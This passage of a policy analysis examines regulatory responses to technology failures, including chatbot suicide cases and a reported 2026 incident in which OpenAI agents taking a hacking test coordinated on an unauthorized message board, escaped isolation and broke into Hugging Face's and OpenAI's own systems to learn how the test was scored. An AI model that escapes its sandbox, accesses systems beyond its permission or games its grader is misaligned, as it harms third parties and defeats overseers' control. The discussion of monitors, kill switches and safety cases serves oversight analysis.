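Three of the five people who died in the early California cases were adults, so the special protections for minors would not have covered them. The protections also depend on the company knowing a user's age, which SB 243 does not require it to check. A separate California law will require operating systems and app stores to pass on users' age ranges from 2027, which should help companies identify minors.

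SB 243's requirement that companies have a suicide protocol also covers adults and comes closest to addressing the failure alleged in the Raine case. But by OpenAI's account, ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam Raine to help. His family objects to what else it said and to the fact that it continued the conversations. A company could meet the referral requirement and still repeat the alleged failure. SB 243 also requires companies to prevent harmful content, but no regulator has to approve the protocol or test it in long conversations. By contrast, a British offshore operator must convince a regulator that its precautions are adequate before it starts work.

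Some families argue that ChatGPT should have alerted the authorities, which SB 243 does not require. Automatic alerts would cause many false alarms because so few users are in danger. Suppose 0.15 percent of 800 million users are at risk in a given week, and software detects 99 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would correctly flag about 1.2 million people and wrongly flag about 800,000, so about 40 percent of the alerts would be false. Human reviewers could remove some of these, but sending the police to everyone the software flagged would frighten many people and might discourage others from talking about suicidal thoughts.

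The annual reports will count referrals but not users or conversations, the same gap that keeps anyone from calculating crash rates from federal robotaxi reports. If referrals double, the state won't be able to tell whether the company gained users, improved its detection or made more people suicidal. A more useful report would give the number of conversations with people at risk and the share in which the chatbot broke its own rules, with separate figures for long conversations.

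Private lawsuits can fill some of these gaps, because families can demand internal documents and have a strong reason to look for faults. But a settlement can end a case before the public learns much, and the terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the court docket. Compensation also depends on the company having money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and is seeking a buyer. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. According to the states' filing, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the app still had more than 20 million monthly users.

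## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and using other software, sometimes for days. The break-in injured nobody, and the agents were taking a test at the time, so it is doubtful that the best-known bill that followed would have covered it.

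### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had contacted each other through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. According to the journalist Yuqing Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000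 agents. METR's written report puts the number in the tens of thousands.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. They gained nothing from it. Most already had the right answer but wrongly inferred that the scoring software would also check how they had found it.

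Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. By then, agents had also gained control of some of OpenAI's research computers, which finally set off an alert. In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. But the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how significant this was and let the tests resume after fixing the flaws they knew about.

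### How often agents behave this way

The share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents one counts.

| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents, if OpenAI launched 10,000 | 7% |
| All agents, if OpenAI launched 30,000 | 2% |
| The 1,200 or so on the message board | 58% |
| The 533 on the board for at least four hours before the attack | More than 90% |

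None of these is a base rate for other settings. If the agents had acted independently, 700 out of 10,000 would give a precise estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.5 to 7.5 percent. But about 95 percent of those involved were copies of a single research model, and they read each other's messages and gave each other assignments. The break-in was closer to one event than to 700 separate ones, so we can learn very little from it about how often such events happen.

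The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had left out many of its public products' safeguards to see what the models could do. In a test OpenAI built afterward, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure by as much as a hundredfold or more. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but if a 7 percent rate fell a hundredfold, 700 out of every million agents would still join an attack. The real number would probably be much lower, since few customers give agents impossible hacking tasks, but nobody has published the figures needed to estimate it.

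The evidence that the behavior will recur is stronger than the evidence about how often it happens. OpenAI's researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. OpenAI found that such communication was rare in training but became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It believes the agents learned to do this from other training, in which it had deliberately let them work together. Other companies also train agents to cooperate, so their models could develop the same fault.

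The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies. Like the federal reports on robotaxi crashes, this count doesn't account for how much the systems were used. It may also be far too low. At the Senate hearing, Democratic senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents may never become public.

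OpenAI already had a safeguard that might have prevented the break-in. It uses automated monitors to read the reasoning that many of its models write down as they work, but it was not running them on this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the attack, and an alert would not have helped if staff had misjudged it, as they misjudged the signs in May. OpenAI's failure to use an existing safeguard during a test was much the same mistake Uber made when it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking during its tests in Arizona.

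METR's investigation had limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to rely on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack, and they made errors that the investigators did not always notice quickly. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. OpenAI also set the scope, and the investigators did not examine whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A regulator would need to know both before deciding how strict to be.

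### Attention and opinion

Americans came to see AI as a much more pressing issue during 2026, but their views on regulating it changed less. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, reports results for both in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Survey | AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress | Want more regulation of AI |
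|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | 60% |
| August 2026 | 11% | Not given |
| September 2026 | 16% | Not given |
| October 2026 | 21% | 66% |

The middle column measures salience and the last measures preference. A person can favor stricter rules for years without caring much whether Congress passes any. Most Americans already wanted more regulation before the break-in, and the number who considered AI a priority changed more than the number who wanted regulation. Even in October, AI was only about level with crime and taxes, and far behind inflation, which 61 percent chose. A member of Congress who did nothing about AI was therefore unlikely to lose many votes over it.

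Another poll shows the same gap between preference and salience. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Lieu's office published the figure two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so much of that support probably existed before people heard of the break-in. People can also easily agree that a dangerous machine should have an off switch, so their support is weak evidence of how much they care.

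The break-in may have raised AI's salience, but the timing does not prove it. Navigator's August figure, the first after the disclosure, was only four points above December's, and most of the increase came later. Coverage of the detailed reports that OpenAI and METR published on August 26 could have produced a delayed effect.

Other events could also explain the rise. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two new models from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality and had to cut off everyone until the government lifted the controls later that month. On August 6, Rep. Ted Lieu spoke of continuing unauthorized hacks by AI agents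 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June over harm to young people, robotaxis were blocking emergency crews, and a congressional election campaign was under way.

When Navigator's respondents chose their top two worries about AI, 44 percent picked safety and security, a category that covered scams and dangerous weapons as well as cyberattacks. Thirty-five percent picked the economy, and the same share picked effects on society, such as fake content. The published results do not show how many respondents had heard of the break-in. Isolating its effect would have required surveys shortly before and after July 21 that asked about it directly.

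### What Congress did

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives and presented it as an answer to the break-in. The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Lieu and Moran had attached an existing proposal to a new event, as Birkland's account of focusing events would predict. Because the bill was already drafted, the two-day interval shows only how fast they could publicize it.

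Two other House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the same day. The bill came from a longer draft the pair had released earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that it would require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days in the draft. The bill is dated July 22, so the break-in could have prompted the shorter deadline, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

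After that, progress was slow. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still asking for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

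On September 16, the Republican senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Unanimous consent is a shortcut that any one senator can block, and the Republican Rand Paul blocked it, so the failure shows little about how the whole Senate would have voted. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared a broad requirement would reach search engines and medical software, and that he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the danger first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. A size threshold like the one in Lieu's bill would meet much of Paul's objection.

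Two weeks later the Republican senator Josh Hawley chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Hawley suggested making developers liable for damage their systems cause, on the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". The senators disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and the Democrat Gary Peters worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate freely. Better evidence about the break-in would do little to settle this dispute, because it is about how China would behave.

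OpenAI moved faster than Congress. By late August it had paused some training, put its largest planned training run on hold and required monitoring in tests where its more capable models use software tools. When a monitor sends one of the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures address the causes of the break-in more directly than a shutdown requirement does. However, OpenAI can reverse them at any time, and they do not apply to other companies.

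### Would the shutdown bill have applied?

Lieu and Moran's bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models and to report certain incidents. After such an incident, if several conditions are met, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company that defied the order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

| What the bill covers | What happened in July |
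|---|---|
| AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million | The main model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably qualifies |
| Companies that offer such technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | OpenAI sells powerful models, but it never offered the main one to anybody |
| Incidents such as a loss of control, "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" | The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend, but they did so during a test |

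The condition about third parties probably doesn't prevent the bill from covering the research model that carried out most of the attack. If the condition applied to each model separately, it would exclude that model, but it would also exclude every newly released model, because a model that came out this year earned nothing last year. The sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted that. It makes more sense to read the bill as covering a company that sells any such technology, and applying to all of that company's powerful models. The department could also clarify this by rule.

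The exclusion for testing is a bigger problem. The bill applies it to every kind of covered incident and repeats it in the definition of a loss of control. OpenAI could argue that ExploitGym was a structured test throughout, and that the bill makes no exception for agents that escape. The government could reply that nobody was testing anything on Hugging Face's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a "controlled environment", which supports the government, but it leaves "other structured testing" undefined. Roll Call reports that the federal cybersecurity agency would decide which incidents count. Under the bill's text, however, the agency would update only the definitions of the companies and the technology.

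This ambiguity would matter more for incident reports than in an emergency. A company has to obey a shutdown order while it appeals, but it initially decides for itself whether an incident is reportable, and OpenAI could reasonably have argued that this one was not.

Excluding some tests is reasonable. Companies deliberately provoke bad behavior to find it, and requiring them to report every instance would send the regulator too many expected results and discourage testing. The bill could avoid this by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment. Any agent that reached another company's computers would then count, even if it started in a test.

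The bill would probably have changed little about the break-in, even if it had clearly covered it. OpenAI was able to stop the agents and began doing so on July 19, when it noticed what was happening. It had failed to notice for more than a week, but the bill does not require companies to monitor their models. The 15-day reporting deadline would not have sped up the disclosure either, since that came a day after OpenAI made the connection. The bill would help most if a company were unable or unwilling to shut down a dangerous system, which is worth preparing for but was not the problem in July.

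Kennedy's bill, by the senator's description, applies to models that a company sells, so it too would apparently not have covered a research model that OpenAI had not released.

### What the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act fits the break-in better. Its list of "critical safety incidents" includes any loss of control of a frontier model, with no exception for tests. For incidents in which a model deceives its developer, the bill does exclude tests designed to bring out deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking.

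This bill also covers more than public products. Large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they decide whether to use a model internally. An independent auditor would check each year whether they were following it. For the very largest developers, a licensed outside organization would also assess whether the framework and precautions were good enough. Such an assessor might have asked why OpenAI ran thousands of agents on a hacking test without the monitors it used elsewhere.

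The bill still has gaps. Its list of definitions omits "loss of control", so a company might not recognize the early signs as reportable. When agents first gained unauthorized control of an internal OpenAI service in late June, for example, OpenAI could have treated this as an ordinary security problem. The bill also defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A framework written around events of that size might not cover a smaller break-in, even one that exposed a serious fault.

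The bill's reliance on outside assessors fits the results of a Navigator Research poll. When people were asked to choose up to three groups they would trust most to regulate AI, 48 percent picked independent experts, 33 percent a new federal agency and 21 percent AI companies. But the Commerce Department would license the bill's assessors, and respondents may have had more independent experts in mind.

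### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29. Yuqing Liu reports that the group accuses the company of violating the state's law against unauthorized computer access. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other organizations' systems without permission, and does not ask for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the break-in was serious. The order would largely prohibit what the law already forbids, but it would let the court punish OpenAI for contempt if its agents broke in again.

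A suit for damages would have been a weak response, because the danger the break-in revealed was much greater than the harm it caused. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hawley's principle would make OpenAI pay for the damage, but the sum might be trivial for a company of its size. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. But Ohm had in mind injuries, deaths and damage to critical infrastructure, so the break-in would probably not have qualified.

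Ohm also pointed out that criminal laws usually require proof that a person intended the act, which is hard when an AI agent chose it. California avoided that difficulty when it sued OpenAI on November 16. The state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI's report could help California because it shows that staff saw warning signs in May and that the monitors were off, but it could also help OpenAI because it shows that the agents used previously unknown software flaws.

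Lawsuits like this could make companies less candid. Regulators fined Cruise for withholding information about its crash, whereas OpenAI has published details that its opponents can now use in court. METR acknowledged that its investigation might also discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. A legal duty to report would reduce the problem, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying silent.

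Congress is not known to have passed any of these bills by early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure. Neither lawsuit is known to have produced a court order. OpenAI and its American competitors remained subject to general laws and to state reporting laws, some of which predated the break-in.

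## What made responses fast or slow, and what form they took

Governments responded to the seven failures at very different speeds, and the number of victims explains little of the difference. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after one death. Britain took between six and 18 months to make its first binding rule after 167 people died on Piper Alpha.

| Failure | Harm | Exposure known? | Time to first binding action | Form | Fit between rule and failure |
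|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, as Germany responded | Perhaps 130 cancer deaths and 2,300 linked to the evacuation, all in Japan | Yes | Days | Shutdowns, then a ban | Poor: no new fault in German reactors |
| Piper Alpha | 167 deaths | Roughly | 6–18 months; over 4 years for safety cases | Design mandate, then safety cases | Good |
| Uber in Tempe | One death | Roughly | 8 days | Suspension of one company | Partial: others could repeat its mistakes |
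| Cruise in San Francisco | One severe injury | Yes | 22 days | Suspension of one company | Good |
| Waymo's freeway errors | No known deaths | Not for closed lanes | Over 3 months after the fault was known | Freeway ban for one company | Good |
| Chatbots and suicide | Several deaths, cause disputed | Number of users, but not the effect on them | 15 months after Sewell Setzer's death | Suicide protocols and reminders | Partial |
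| Hugging Face break-in | Some private data taken | No | None known after 4½ months | Bills and lawsuits | No rule yet |

The last column is a judgment about whether the action makes the same failure less likely. The table uses Germany as the example for nuclear accidents because it acted fastest. American rules after Three Mile Island were much better matched to the accident that prompted them, but took years to complete.

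Most of the quick actions stopped one company or closed existing plants, while the slow ones set conditions for a whole industry. They were quicker partly because an order to stop is easier to write than a standard for operating safely.

### Powers an agency already had

In these cases, whether officials already had the legal power to act explains the speed of the response better than anything else. Arizona's governor, California's DMV and the German government could all act without waiting for a new law. Legislatures had to write new laws for chatbots, and Congress is still working on its bills about AI agents.

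A mass poisoning in 1937 shows how much can depend on the exact power an agency holds. The S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, in a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The law did not require toxicity tests, and the company did none before selling the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, diluents*, counts 105 deaths.

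The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the drug only on a technicality. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal way to ensure its recovery. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. With help from local officials, doctors and the press, they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons.

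An agency may also have a power and not use it. By July 2026, eight years after the Tempe crash, NHTSA had not proposed its rules for how driverless cars behave. Agencies also use the powers they have even when those powers are poorly suited to the harm. The FDA charged Massengill with mislabeling a poison, much as NHTSA later fined Cruise for its reports rather than for how its cars drove.

### A proposal already drafted

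The poisoning also contributed to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes the usual scholarly account of such laws, in which a dramatic event shows the dangers of an unregulated market, the public is outraged, and politicians respond with new rules. This "tragedy" account competes with the theory that industries shape regulation to serve themselves.

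The 1938 law fits the tragedy account only in part. Senator Royal Copeland had introduced the original bill in June 1933, more than four years before the deaths. Cavers (1939), a law professor who had helped draft the law, recalls in his history, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. The fight was over how strong it would be. In 1936 the House rejected a compromise by 190 votes to 70 because it would have let the FDA police advertising that affected health. Many members wanted to leave all advertising to the Federal Trade Commission.

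Congress settled that dispute in the Commission's favor with a separate law in early 1938, then passed the drug act in June, about eight months after the deaths. So both the poisoning and the end of the dispute came between the bill's failure and the act's passage.

The public did not follow the bill closely either. Cavers found only one front-page story about it in the *New York Times* index, from 1935. Five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history, nevertheless credits public outcry with pushing the bill through Congress. Both accounts could be right, since people who didn't know about the bill could still have been horrified by the deaths, and their horror could have worried members of Congress.

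The deaths probably had more effect on the law's form than on whether it passed. Cavers and the other drafters had kept the FDA as an agency that acted only after a violation, and Cavers thought Congress would not have accepted a broad licensing system. After the poisoning, members introduced bills for special controls on new drugs, and the final act included such controls. Most of the law predated the poisoning, as Birkland's account of focusing events would predict, but its most important section, on new drugs, did not. That section fitted the failure well, since Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have shown the elixir to be deadly.

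The next major American drug law addressed its disaster less directly. Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of birth defects, mostly outside the United States, and in 1962 Congress passed drug amendments that were already pending. *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, an Econlib opinion piece critical of the amendments, argues that they had almost nothing to do with thalidomide, because the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs under the 1938 act. The amendments are best known for requiring proof that a drug works. But the argument is overstated, because they also tightened control of drug trials, through which American doctors had given thalidomide to patients.

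Britain's offshore rules and Germany's phase-out also drew on earlier proposals, and California's chatbot bill predated Adam Raine's death. But having a draft does not guarantee a fast response. Lieu and Moran had a draft of their shutdown bill before OpenAI's disclosure, and it is not known to have passed. The Tempe crash may have helped to stop the Senate's pending self-driving bill. An existing draft therefore helps predict the content of a government's response more than its timing.

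### A company to hold responsible

People could identify the company behind each of the seven failures, so these cases cannot show whether knowing the company speeds up the response. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyzes a larger set of 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories. The database's editors had marked 48 of these incidents as having drawn a response.

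| Who was responsible | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a response |
|---|---|---|
| One known organization both developed and deployed the system | 45% | 33% |
| Developer and deployer both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

On these figures, a known company does not make a response more likely. The first row is weak evidence that it makes one less likely, because the gap between 16 incidents and the expected 22 could easily be chance. The second row is stronger evidence, with about 14 incidents where one would expect four or five. But 80 percent of the incidents in that row involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The editors began marking responses in 2023, just as reports of deepfakes surged, so the timing may explain part of the difference.

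A "response" in this database is also very different from a new rule. Of the 163 reports that editors marked as responses, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer volunteered. Many of the rest described what victims, schools or lawmakers did.

One incident, at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, drew 21 of these reports. In October 2023 the school learned that someone had circulated AI-generated nude images of female students. The police never recovered any images. A 14-year-old who believed she was among more than 30 victims started a charity and lobbied in Washington with her mother. New Jersey promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced an existing bill against such images. In 2025 Congress passed a different bill, the Take It Down Act. Richards and colleagues suggest that people demanded a law partly because there was no one to hold to account.

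Rules are easier to enforce against a known company, because a regulator can suspend a company's permit more easily than it can withdraw software from thousands of strangers. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* contrasts robotaxis, which a few companies run under government permits, with deepfake software, which anonymous users had copied thousands of times before anyone tried to govern it. The paper estimates deepfake risk from reported incidents, adjusted for media attention and the availability of the software. The estimate fell significantly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but not after broader measures such as the EU's AI Act. This is not a fair test of the AI Act, because most of its duties had not taken effect when the data ended in September 2025.

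### Sympathetic victims

Many of the people who died from the elixir were children with sore throats, and the best-known chatbot cases involve teenagers. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a conference panel in Dublin where the Oxford researcher Gill Whitehead said that society has very little tolerance for harm to children and that she expects more incidents to bring more regulation. Another panelist, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, warned that such harms are hard to spot and their causes hard to prove. Both observations fit the chatbot cases, where both American parties supported new rules but the first rule still took 15 months.

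Sympathy alone does not explain which victims get a response. In Chicago, a Black man spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors dropped a murder charge for lack of evidence. The case had relied on ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues found only one recorded response in the category of harms from government systems. Detroit changed how its police used facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

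A company's response can also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, but it opened a formal investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organization. Richards and colleagues suggest that organizations have more power than individual users to demand answers, though two incidents cannot establish this.

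Who the victims are seems to affect the form of a rule more than how quickly it is adopted. Several of the chatbot rules apply only to minors, although adults also died. Sympathy probably has the most effect when someone like Megan Garcia or the Westfield student turns it into a campaign.

### A crash in China

These patterns come almost entirely from American and British cases, so a Chinese one is a useful check. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, crashed on an expressway in Anhui province and killed three university students. By Xiaomi's account, the car was using its driver-assistance system at 116 kilometers per hour as it approached roadworks. The system issued a warning and began to slow the car, and the driver took over. The car hit a concrete barrier a few seconds later.

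On April 16, 18 days after the crash, China's industry ministry called in dozens of carmakers. It told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver-assistance systems, and not to test changes to these systems on customers' cars without approval. The ministry and the market regulator had already tightened control of such systems and their software updates in a joint notice in February, before the crash. The ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard that September.

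The response was about as fast as California's response to Cruise, which suggests that an agency with existing powers can act quickly in very different political systems. But this case also had an earlier proposal, a well-known company and young victims, so it is unclear how much each of the four explanations contributed to the speed. The advertising rule addresses only some of the problems the crash exposed. It may discourage drivers from trusting the system too much, but it does not give them more time when the system hands back control.

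### Failures that changed little

People are more likely to remember a failure if a response followed it, so these cases are a biased sample. A fair test would start with every failure of a certain kind and count how many led to new rules.

The history of the 1938 act includes earlier failures that did not lead to legislation. After the elixir deaths, the FDA's head, Walter Campbell, reminded the public that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had killed and blinded people for years and was still doing so. He also listed liver damage from cinchophen, a painkiller, and poisonings from radium and thyroid preparations. All of these products harmed people under the same weak law, but none had broken the deadlock in Congress. Perhaps the elixir had more effect because it killed so many people within two months and nobody could seriously dispute the cause.

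The AI incident database contains 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, most of which drew little response. Richards and colleagues noticed more criticism of Tesla itself when its cars hit parked emergency vehicles. The database depends on what journalists choose to report and what a few volunteers submit, so it leaves out many failures that nobody noticed.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared reported incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events in the history of self-driving cars, including fatal crashes, regulations and company decisions. None of the events was followed by a statistically significant change. Reports fell after four of the nine events that the researchers expected to increase them, and rose after four of the eight expected to reduce them.

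The study did not measure regulation or public fear, so this result does not show that the events had no effect on them. The study also had little chance of finding a change, because its database held only 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten years, or about four in a typical six-month period. Even a doubling could have gone undetected. News reports are also a poor measure of safety. Monthly incidents in the database had a correlation of only 0.12 with the collisions that companies had to report to California. After Cruise stopped operating, its collisions fell to almost zero, but recorded incidents in the database rose because coverage of Cruise had surged.

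Some regulation also comes without a disaster. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after the successful release of ChatGPT. California and New York passed laws on reporting serious AI incidents in 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in. Bracy links governments' renewed interest in regulation in 2026 partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Anyone who studies only failures will miss these cases and overestimate how much regulation depends on disasters.

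### The argument over warning shots

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect or hope for a "warning shot", an event serious enough to make governments act but small enough to recover from. Supporters of this idea often cite Chernobyl. Within five months of the 1986 accident, countries agreed on two binding treaties, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them.

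Conditions after Chernobyl were unusually favorable for a treaty. The fallout crossed borders, and scientists could trace it to a Soviet reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft one, and both sides in the Cold War were members. Three Mile Island had produced no treaty because the harm stayed within one country. Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a nonbinding action plan, perhaps partly because the 1986 treaties already existed.

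The ozone layer is another case in which preparation came first. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans could damage it. When others discovered the ozone hole in 1985, a United Nations agency had already built a framework for negotiations. DuPont, a leading maker of the chemicals, was developing substitutes and came to support controls. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Covid-19 did far more visible harm, but countries disagreed about where the virus had come from and took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which the United States did not join.

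These are a few famous cases in which several helpful conditions occurred together, so they cannot show which condition mattered most. An AI failure might lack most of these conditions. No international body for AI has the International Atomic Energy Agency's combination of expertise and diplomatic standing, and it may be hard to tell whether a model, its user or its developer caused the harm.

Skeptics make the more basic objection that whether an incident is a "warning shot" depends on how people interpret it. After a near miss, people who already fear the technology will emphasize the failure, while others will emphasize how little damage it did. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, many people found it funny, and the company adjusted the software. If similar failures keep happening without serious harm, people may get used to them.

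Companies also try to influence how people interpret a failure. After Tay, Microsoft described releasing the chatbot to a huge audience on Twitter as the logical next step in testing it. Richards and colleagues object that this encourages the public to accept mass release as a normal way to test a product. People could similarly disagree about the Hugging Face break-in, which can accurately be described either as agents escaping control and attacking another company or as an artificial test with many safeguards switched off.

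The usual reply is that people are more likely to recognize a failure as a warning if they already understand the danger and have a remedy ready. The elixir deaths support this. Massengill's owner denied responsibility and insisted that the product had been made without error. But Campbell had been working on a stronger law since 1933 and could immediately explain how the existing one had failed.

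*AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) describes a smaller success. In 2020 a Twitter user posted two long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's cropping software showed McConnell both times. Other users repeated the test with their own pictures, even with characters from *The Simpsons*, and the company later abandoned the software without any new law. Shaffer Shane argues that the test spread because anyone could repeat it and the result was easy to understand. Outsiders cannot repeat the Hugging Face break-in, so they have to rely on the accounts of OpenAI and the investigators it let in.

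Preparation can also help opponents of regulation. After a cyberattack that used AI, for example, a company could argue that defenders need more powerful AI, and many governments would find that persuasive. Being prepared also doesn't make a group's interpretation of an accident correct. Germany's anti-nuclear movement was well prepared for Fukushima, but the accident was weak evidence about German reactors.

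## Reporting failures in safety cases for advanced AI

People argue about what a failure means partly because nobody agreed beforehand on what would count as a sign of danger. A safety case can settle some of this in advance. Each of its claims implies that certain events will never or only rarely happen, so when one does, the developer can work out which claims are still justified.

### How a failure changes a claim

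Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case for ExploitGym, the hacking test its agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. The top claim might have been that the test would harm nobody outside the company, supported in part by the claim that agents in the test cannot reach outside systems. This second claim is categorical, so a single escape refutes it, no matter how many agents the company has run.

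The claim would have failed in late May, more than a month before the break-in, when a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The easiest revision would be to close the gap the agents had used and repeat the claim. OpenAI's managers did something similar in early July, when they fixed the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume. But the claim covers every way out, so it is hard to defend after closing just one, when the agents' task is to find and exploit software flaws.

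A better revision would accept that agents may escape. OpenAI could claim that a monitor will alert staff within ten minutes of an escape, and that staff will stop the test before the agent controls any outside system. It would need new evidence for this, such as drills in which staff release an agent into a simulated outside network and time the response. OpenAI's estimate of how its current monitors would have performed in July is too weak to support the claim. Until the drills succeed, the top claim has no support and the test should not run. Any other safety case that relied on the same network has also lost its support.

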